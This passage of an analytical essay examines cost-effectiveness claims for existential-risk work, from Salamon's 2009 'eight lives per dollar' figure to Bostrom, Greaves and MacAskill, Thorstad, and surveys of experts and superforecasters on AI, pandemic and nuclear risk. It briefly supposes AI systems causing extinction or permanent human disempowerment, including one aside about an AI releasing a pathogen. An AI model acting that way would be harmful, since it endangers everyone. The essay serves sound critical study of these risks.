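# Claims that some work on existential risk matters far more than other work, and how they are tested

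## What is claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Over the past 25 years, a small community of researchers and donors has formed to work on existential risks, especially those from artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Many of its members believe that reducing these risks does far more good than ordinary charity. Some also believe that particular projects, people or years matter hundreds or thousands of times more than others. These beliefs influence where people give money and which careers they choose, but they are hard to check because there are no deaths to count when a catastrophe doesn't happen.

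### Eight lives per dollar

In 2011, readers of LessWrong, a forum used by much of this community, discussed a claim that a dollar given to the Singularity Institute saves about eight lives. The institute, a non-profit that worked on the safety of AI more capable than humans, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a much later forum discussion, *Can Bill Gates save a life for under USD2 000*, one participant put the cost of saving a life at roughly $600 for the charity Development Media International and $900 for another, Lafiya. By these figures, a dollar given to the institute would save about 5,000 to 7,000 times as many lives as a dollar given to either charity, ignoring inflation.

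The number goes back to Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, who spoke at its Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. Ross (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists her talk as *How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation*. In a comment on the institute's appeal for donations (Singularity Institute, 2011), a reader quoted her from a transcript: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." She had just given the same number for half a day of somebody's time, and the number also appeared on her slide.

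A listener who reworked her figures in a forum post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, listed the four probabilities she had multiplied:

- that someone eventually builds such an AI, before humanity dies out for some other reason: 80%
- that the AI, without safeguards, kills everyone: 80%
- that people manage to produce safeguards: 40%
- that current work is what saves them: 30%

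The product is 7.7%, which the listener gave as 7%. Seven percent of seven billion people is 490 million lives. At 800 lives per $100, saving that many would cost about $61 million. At 800 lives per half day of work, it would take about 600,000 half days, or about 1,200 years of full-time work. At $100 per half day, that work would cost about $50,000 a year per person, which suggests that the two headline numbers were a single estimate, converted between money and time using a salary.

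Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, said it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and advised anyone who thought the stakes might be high to recalculate more carefully. But she also said that she had discussed it with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought that a slower arrival of powerful AI might make the result ten times smaller, but that it would still be an unprecedented amount of good for the money. That is a lot of confidence to place in four guesses multiplied together, and people at the institute later disowned it.

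Listeners disagreed about what the 7% meant. A blogger covering the summit for The New Atlantis (2009) guessed that it was the chance of the world ending, and found the whole exercise silly. According to the listener, it was the chance that current work would prevent the end of the world, and the chance of an AI catastrophe without safeguards was 64%. When the figure resurfaced in 2011, Peter Wildeford commented under the appeal that eight lives per dollar was "an awful, awful lot" and that he would give his money to the institute if it was true. Another commenter thought that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

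One commenter did something more useful and ran the number backwards. Eight lives out of seven billion is about one in a billion, so each dollar would have to cut the probability of extinction by one in a billion. Suppose that the institute spends about half a million dollars a year (the budget that the commenter's result requires) and that donors double it:

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

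Doubling the budget for one year would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting human extinction. The commenter did not find this obviously crazy, though it was a higher chance than they would assign to an organization just for saying that it worked on extinction. They noted that they had ignored donation matching and assumed the second half million would be as productive as the first. Someone replied that the result fit their own estimates, and that no credible procedure could give a figure ten or more times lower.

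The check shows that the claim is not absurd on its face, but it adds no evidence that the claim is true. "One in 2,000" and "eight lives per dollar" express the same claim in different units, although the first sounds modest and the second outlandish.

In September 2013 a critic republished the estimate as a statement about donations to MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI wrote that he did not think the estimate was anywhere near as robust as Salamon had said. Salamon agreed. She said that the issue looked more complicated to her than it had in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower "(though still high)", and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

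### The chain of factors

Nearly every claim of this type has the same structure, whatever numbers go into it:

$$\text{expected lives saved per dollar} = \frac{V \times P \times S \times C}{K}$$

Here *V* is the value at stake, measured in lives. *P* is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody makes the effort, *S* is the share of that probability which the effort removes, and *C* is the chance that the same improvement would not have happened anyway. *K* is the cost. In Salamon's version, *V* is seven billion and *P* is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The remaining 0.4 × 0.3 has to cover both *S* and *C*, and it is not clear how much of the 0.3 is the chance that the work succeeds and how much is the chance that nobody else would do it later.

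Because the factors multiply, moderate errors compound. Halving each of her four probabilities divides her answer by 16, to about half a life per dollar, which would still be hundreds of times better than the health charities. This is presumably why she thought her conclusion was robust. But the last factors could be off by much more than a factor of two. The chance of eventual AI might be 60% rather than 80%, but the share of the risk that a few dozen people remove could be a tenth, a millionth, zero, or even negative if their work backfires.

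The formula gives an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a comment on *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote that lowering existential risk by 1% saves 70 million expected lives, even if one counts only people who already exist. The reduction would never save exactly 70 million people, because it either makes no difference or saves everybody.

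Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who had written the post, accepted expected values in principle. He said that, if he were very confident in the numbers, he would give money to remove a risk of one in a billion that a billion people die early. He worried about Pascal's mugging, a problem in which a stranger promises an enormous reward, nobody can say how unlikely the stranger is to deliver it, and a victim who maximizes expected value hands over their wallet.

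Beckstead replied that a person can be unsure of an exact probability and still be sure of a minimum. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he would put it at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold, though he granted that someone who felt confident it was over 0.01% should reach a different conclusion. Beckstead's point seems right for the probability of a catastrophe. It is weaker for the probability that a given donation prevents one, where the highest minimum a person can justify may be zero. Beckstead suggested, though he said he could not prove it, that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower existential risk by one in a billion. Salamon estimated about the same reduction for *every dollar*. His figure was a minimum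 and hers was a best guess, so they do not contradict each other, but for a donor who gives $100,000 over a lifetime they differ by a factor of 100,000.

Changes in risk this small are measured in basis points and microdooms. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%) of existential risk, so an effort that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so an effort that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9999% removes one microdoom. One basis point equals 100 microdooms. The commenter's 1 in 2,000 is five basis points, or 500 microdooms. At a cost of half a million dollars, that is $100,000 per basis point, or $1,000 per microdoom. Later estimates of what one more researcher or dollar achieves use the same units.

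A donor also needs to know whether an estimate describes the average effect or the marginal effect. The average effect is the total result divided by the total spending or the number of people. The marginal effect is the difference made by one more dollar or one more person. If one researcher finds nine errors in a safety plan and a second finds one more, the average is five errors each, but the marginal effect of the second researcher is one. Salamon introduced her figures by saying "You can divide it up", which suggests an average over all the work, but her audience was deciding about the next $100. A commenter on *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* wrote that, for their own decisions, they needed to know the difference they could make on the margin.

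The factor *C* concerns counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or project. In its 2011 appeal, for example, the Singularity Institute told readers that a group of backers would match every donation dollar for dollar, up to $125,000, and that this was a chance to "double your impact". The institute's bank statement would look the same whether or not the backers would have given their $125,000 anyway. If they would have, a reader who sends $100 brings the institute only $100 more than it would otherwise have received. If they would have kept their money, the reader's $100 brings in $200.

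### Claims about causes, projects, people and moments

"This matters a thousand times more" can refer to a whole problem, one organization's attempt to solve it, an individual, or a period of history. People easily switch from one meaning to another.

In the discussion under GiveWell's post, Paul Crowley suggested that, for anyone who values total utility, it is hard to see how even the most efficient charity for people alive today could begin to match one that achieves a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with this if taken literally, but said people often jumped from there to the conclusion that existential risk charities are the best ones to support, and he saw "an enormous gulf between these ideas". Crowley was making a claim about a cause. It applies only to charities that do reduce the risk, and Karnofsky was not convinced that any of the ideas he had heard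 would have a non-negligible effect. In his post, he judged that the risks from AI are enormous and deserve serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute is not a strong opportunity for a donor.

The claim that each dollar donated to the institute saves eight lives is a claim about a project, but it is disputed whether Salamon meant it that way. When the critic republished the figure in 2013, a defender objected that she had estimated the value of getting advanced AI right by any route, and that the institute studied only one. But The New Atlantis reported that she ended the talk by asking people to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute, so her listeners could reasonably have applied the figure to the institute.

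The listener who reworked her numbers showed how much can depend on the connection. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* gives only a 20% chance to the world the institute was preparing for, in which intelligence has a clean theory, and this cuts the 7% to 1.4%. It gives a 60% chance to a world in which intelligence is messy and contextual. Other work might have about a 3% chance of saving that world, or 1.8% after weighting. The paper argues that money for the institute might do slight harm there by drawing effort and approval towards the wrong kind of research. On these numbers, AI matters about as much as before, but the case for funding the institute shrinks by at least four fifths.

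Grantmakers have acted on the same distinction. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, later recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. Evidence that an organization is well run is also only weak evidence of how large its effect is. The 2011 appeal listed a summit, three chapters in an academic volume and a simpler website, and quoted the investor Peter Thiel praising the staff for doing a phenomenal job on a shoestring budget. All of that could be true of an institute that had not changed the probability of extinction.

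Muehlhauser made a claim about a person when he defended his own pay. He earned $48,000 a year for 60-hour weeks, or $15.38 an hour, and wrote that the institute would find it very hard to get as much value for its money as it got by buying more of his hours. This compares his hours with the institute's other uses of money, so it could be true even if the institute achieved nothing. Claims about people more often concern past actions, such as those of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983.

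Salamon's other talk at the 2009 summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, made a claim about a moment. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design still smarter AI systems. Salamon argued that it could run faster than humans can think, and that trying to steer it once it had begun would be like trying to control an atomic bomb in mid-explosion. She concluded that the time to think about shaping it "is now". Her argument supports doing this work before the explosion, which is a weaker claim than that it should be done now. She said that nobody knew what year such AI would arrive, and her argument gives no reason to think that work in 2009 is more valuable than work in 2019, so long as both come before the explosion. Even if the date were certain, it would apply equally to everyone alive at the time, so it could not show that one person was better placed to help than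 another.

Karnofsky was similarly bothered that the arguments he heard for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good regardless of almost any facts about "our world and times", or of the specific proposals and people involved. Such an argument may be enough to justify choosing a cause, but it can't justify choosing a particular decade, organization or person, because it would apply equally to any of them.

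## How much preventing a catastrophe is worth

Salamon set *V*, the value at stake, at seven billion lives, roughly the number of people alive when she spoke. Many later estimates also count people not yet born, which can make *V* a million times larger or more.

### Counting future people

The best-known calculation is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about 100 years, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so a cut in existential risk of that size is worth

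$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8} \text{ lives}$$

or a hundred times a million lives. That cut is only a hundredth of a microdoom. A whole microdoom would be worth ten billion lives, which is more than everyone now alive.

Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call 10¹⁶ future lives a typical lower-end estimate. It leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Bostrom included both and arrived at 10⁵² lives. He gave this number a 1% chance of being right and concluded that cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, ten billion times more, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far larger than the number of lives a donor could save in any other way.

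Bostrom assumed that a good life is equally valuable whenever it is lived, and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks nothing is lost when happy people are never born will reject most of his *V*. From his assumptions he derived "maxipok", the rule of thumb that people should maximize the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs. He offered it as an aid to setting priorities and accepted that there are other moral ends.

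In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) explicitly compared reducing extinction risk with ordinary charity. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority of our time, and their strong version holds that those effects are the most important feature of what we do today. Their benchmark was antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimated how many future lives $100 spent on reducing extinction risk would add, using three guesses at the expected number of future beings.

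| Lives per $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On their lowest estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, and it is the row with the least evidence behind it. They assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk, while acknowledging that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They called these numbers conservative, but the 1% is the same sort of guess as Salamon's.

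Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people comes from how expected values treat uncertainty. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to it. The largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously therefore determines nearly the whole total. Greaves and MacAskill understood why this would make readers uneasy, so they also gave the two lower estimates.

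### Counting only people alive today

About eight billion people are alive, so averting one microdoom saves 8,000 of them in expectation. At $4,000 per life, bednets would save 8,000 people for $32 million. Any project that averts a microdoom for less than that saves more lives per dollar in expectation than bednets, even counting only people alive today.

People disagree about the cost of a microdoom. The LessWrong commenter who worked backwards from Salamon's number got $1,000. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI safety imply $100 million, or $12,500 per present life, which is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. On their numbers, a donor has to care about future people to prefer AI safety to bednets.

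Governments pay far more than $4,000 to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's standard cost-benefit method to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if one occurred. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year for ten years to get $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

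Shulman and Thornley are careful about every part of the calculation except the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend that number, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think this is a low bar, and that 0.5 points is a better estimate. But the thought experiment only restates the claim. If the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, the package costs more than it is worth to Americans.

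The package could pass a cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives per dollar than the best charities. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, which is 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Shulman and Thornley are writing about what governments should fund, so this is no objection to their argument. They want governments to avoid the longtermist argument because it could justify cutting Social Security and medical care to build sealed underground colonies for a tiny reduction in risk, which voters would never accept. They also think governments could get most of the risk reduction that longtermists want by following ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

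The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much of its income a society should spend if its members care only about themselves. His main inputs were:

- the risk of extinction from AI if nobody spends anything: 1%, faced once, after ten years
- the part of that risk that any amount of money could remove: 50%
- the share of the removable part that a full year's GDP would remove: 50%
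- the value of an average American's remaining life: $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption
- the weight on future generations: zero

With these inputs, the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too low or spending did too little to reduce it.

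The 15.8% seems inconsistent with Jones's valuation, at least in his draft of March 2025. He puts the value of avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP comes to about $134,000 per person, but it removes only a third of that risk, which is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the formula uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate what people give up.

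In Jones's model, spending money is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the risk, is greater than 1. This product is 3 in his baseline. If the cost covers all ten years, it falls to about 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so the 8.1% is probably too high as well.

Jones's simpler point still holds. Americans should be willing to pay up to about $100,000 each to remove a 1% risk of death entirely, which is more than a year's GDP. Whether they should pay depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones assumed that a dollar removes about a hundredth as much risk as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, and neither assumption is based on data. The first billion dollars would be worth $33 billion to Americans alone on Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, but less than it cost on Jones's.

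### What later risks do to the value of surviving this one

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but objects that the usual calculations treat survival this century as if it guaranteed survival in every later century.

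A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every century humanity survives has value *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If *r* is 20%, that is only four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

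$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The *r* cancels out, so removing *all* of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.01%. If the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future that people save will probably be shorter.

In the same model, with ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk per century, averting one microdoom is worth 50,000 lives, about six times as much as when only present people count. For it to be worth Bostrom's ten billion lives, the risk per century would have to be one in a million. Some advocates argue that the risk is very high to show that work on it is important, but unless they expect the risk to fall later, a higher estimate makes averting each microdoom worth less.

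Thorstad makes three corrections to earlier estimates. The first is to distinguish cumulative risk from risk per period. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ applies to the total risk over a billion years, but people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. If the risk is the same in every century, it has to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. Reducing cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸ could therefore require an enormous and permanent improvement in safety.

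Thorstad applied his correction for background risk, the risk from everything that a project does not address, to a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. In one of their models, this cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose about 400-fold, to between $7,100 and $20,000, because humanity would probably die out from something else within a few centuries even if it escaped the pandemic. He then counted the cut in pandemic risk for this century only, whereas the original estimate had counted it for every century. This raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000, about 2,000 times the original. He puts the cost of good global health work at about $100 per year of life. With a background risk of 1%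 per century, the cost of the biosecurity work would rise much less, but still about 100-fold.

His correction for population dynamics applies to *v* itself. Many estimates assume that people will fill whatever space they have, but global fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe occurs. MacAskill described a future with 5 × 10¹⁶ people, about two million times as many. With 30 billion people still to come, averting a microdoom would save fewer than 40,000 present and future lives.

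Nobody can forecast birth rates a thousand years ahead with much confidence, so Thorstad also tested a far more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humans spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad slowed the expansion to five light years per thousand years, reasoning that settlers would fill one planet before leaving for the next. Work on survival beats spending on global health in Tarsney's version if extinction risk is below 1.34% per century, but in the slower version the risk has to be below 0.145%.

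### Replies to Thorstad

The simple model assumes that existential risk never changes. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. People who accept it often expect that humans will settle many star systems, so that no single disaster can reach everyone, or that advanced AI will make civilization much safer.

If the hypothesis is true, reducing this century's risk is worth far more. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth about a million centuries of human life. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, adds 2,000*v*, compared with 0.01*v* in the constant-risk model.

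The danger also has to end soon. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries, humanity has only a 13% chance of getting through the other nine, and the 2,000*v* shrinks to about 270*v*. If it stays there for 100 centuries, the chance of getting through the rest is about one in four billion, and the safe period adds almost nothing. Thorstad thinks anyone who assumes a high present risk has no other clearly viable way to reach astronomical values. He also doubts that later generations would keep the risk so low. Each generation would have to make all the sacrifices that its own caution required, while most of the benefit went to people not yet born, and the present generation cannot force later ones to make those sacrifices.

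A critic who replied to Thorstad in December 2025 argued that the hypothesis doesn't need to be likely. If there is a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after surviving the present danger, the expected value of the future falls by a factor of 100, from 10⁵² to 10⁵⁰. The critic made the same argument about population. Even a 1% chance that people will try to fill the available space reduces the value by only another factor of 100. To bring the total down to an ordinary size, the probability of a large future would have to fall as fast as its size grows, and the critic thought it very hard to justify being so confident that a large future won't happen.

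This reply succeeds if the starting number is 10⁵². With smaller numbers, the result depends on the project. If Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is divided by 100, AI safety still saves one life per $100, 40 times as many as bednets. Pandemic preparedness saves 0.0002 lives per $100, less than a hundredth as many as bednets.

A commenter on the reply pointed out that it also changes the argument. The original argument required only dangerous technology and a large number of future people. The new one also requires a technology that could remove nearly all other risks, and people who don't expect superintelligent AI have little reason to believe in one. The argument then depends on a small probability of an enormous future, and people disagree about whether probabilities that small should guide decisions.

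### Smaller catastrophes

A large future may also make it important to prevent disasters that leave survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second was far worse because survivors of the first could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept his ethics but question whether the population would recover. For each type of disaster, they divide the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. Both shares are 100% for extinction, so its ratio is 1. If populations recover, smaller disasters have ratios below 1.

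In the Malthusian model, where food and land limit population size, a population recovers after a catastrophe because survivors have more resources each and raise more children. But in that model, a permanent increase in farmland also raises the population permanently, so saving lives isn't the only way to increase the number of future people.

In a model where social norms determine family size, a population that loses half its people stays 50% smaller than it would have been, and every disaster has a ratio of 1. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children and may have fewer. Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of that model gives ratios above 1 for disasters that kill more than about 13% of people. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4 when about 35% die. They warn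 against reading much into those values.

Their more general argument is about disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all factories and buildings, each survivor would have about as much capital as before. Wages wouldn't change, so people would have no economic reason to have more children. The population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been, which again makes the ratio 1.

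Ranking risks by these ratios requires the generous assumption that governments already divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. A forum summary of the chapter adds that nobody can buy protection against one size of disaster alone. Money for pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of both mild outbreaks and extinction, so the differences between the ratios partly average out. The chapter weakens the claim that preventing extinction is uniquely valuable, but it gives no reason to think that preventing extinction is worth less than its advocates believe.

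The size of the future doesn't help in choosing which extinction risk to work on. Human extinction would eliminate the same future whether a pathogen or an AI system caused it, so *V* is identical in both calculations. If *V* is large enough, work against either risk will look better than bednets. In Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $100 spent on AI safety does about 5,000 times as much good as $100 spent on pandemic preparedness, whether the future holds 10¹⁴ beings or 10²⁴. The entire difference comes from their assumptions about how likely each catastrophe is and how much it costs to reduce that likelihood.

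## How artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear war are ranked against each other

People deciding whether to work on AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons often compare them by scale, tractability and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains this approach in detail. 80,000 Hours developed its version from a method created by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

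Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases the effort, so it is higher where fewer people already work. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, gives the units, most of which cancel:

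$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra person or dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person or dollar}}$$

Suppose a risk is 1%, 500 people work on it, and doubling their number would remove a tenth of the risk. A 1% risk is 10,000 microdooms, so the doubling would remove 1,000 of them, or two on average for each of the 500 newcomers. Scale corresponds to *V* × *P* in the chain of factors behind Salamon's estimate, and the other two terms together correspond to *S*/*K*. No term corresponds to *C*, although 80,000 Hours tells readers to ask how likely it is that someone else would step in.

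80,000 Hours scores the terms on a logarithmic scale because they vary so much between problems. Two extra points mean ten times as much, so it adds the scores instead of multiplying them. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, but treats a gap of three points or less, up to about 30-fold, as more of a close call. Some of its totals differ by a factor of 10,000, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large, because a very high score may be a mistake and work on a problem that seems unimportant may prove useful in unexpected ways.

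Each term can also mislead. Narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does compared with "global health", so it would be unfair to compare AI as a whole with the single most promising pandemic project. People may neglect a problem for a good reason. Solvability is usually the hardest term to score because it requires a prediction. When 80,000 Hours adopted the current definition, it suggested that doubling the resources might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, and only 1% where progress is slow. Two risks of the same size could therefore differ up to a hundredfold in solvability.

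### How large people think the risks are

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six. He put the risk from AI at 10%, from engineered pathogens at 3.3% and from nuclear war at 0.1%. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares these estimates with the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts. They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

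The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers for 2100, with Ord's figures in the last column. The "experts" in each row are specialists in that risk.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Ord, existential catastrophe |
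|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |

AI ranks first in every column about extinction or existential catastrophe, but forecasters disagree about which risk comes second. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pathogens were 33 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause an existential catastrophe. His figures cover 20 more years and include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Including those outcomes probably raises his figure for AI more than his figures for the other risks.

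Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives a crude estimate of the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction, which helps show where superforecasters and experts disagree. For superforecasters, the share is about 18% for AI catastrophes, 2% for nuclear ones and 1% for those caused by engineered pathogens. For experts, the shares are 25%, 7% and 33%. The two groups' estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity differ by less than a factor of four, but their estimates of the chance that one would kill nearly everybody differ by a factor of 100.

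That factor of 100 depends on very few people. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. Of the 14 who started, eight were graduate students, and FRI had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. FRI also kept the question about extinction from pathogens out of the team discussions, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so these experts never had to defend their number. Their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two forecasts, or may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

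The largest survey, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, covers only AI. It surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how AI Impacts framed the question. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had assigned three versions of the question at random, and that every version had a median of 5% or 10%.

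This is a fair response to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't show that the researchers had good grounds for their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some may be calm because they haven't encountered the arguments. But people who seek out the arguments may already be inclined to believe them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

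The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 participants from two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical of it. The groups still disagreed, with the concerned group putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group putting it at 0.12%.

The newest panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario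 and about two thirds in the rapid one. Even the 10% estimate is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, although these were different people answering under different assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three of the five percentage points coming from AI.

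For nuclear weapons, Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people by 2045 was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, according to a PR Newswire press release, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Two years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had put the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050 at 1.83%. Any disaster that large would also kill more than ten million, so the lower threshold should have the higher probability. The five extra years can explain the difference only if a large part of the danger falls between 2045 and 2050. The two groups of superforecasters were different, but careful people with good records evidently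 can't estimate this probability to within a factor of two.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

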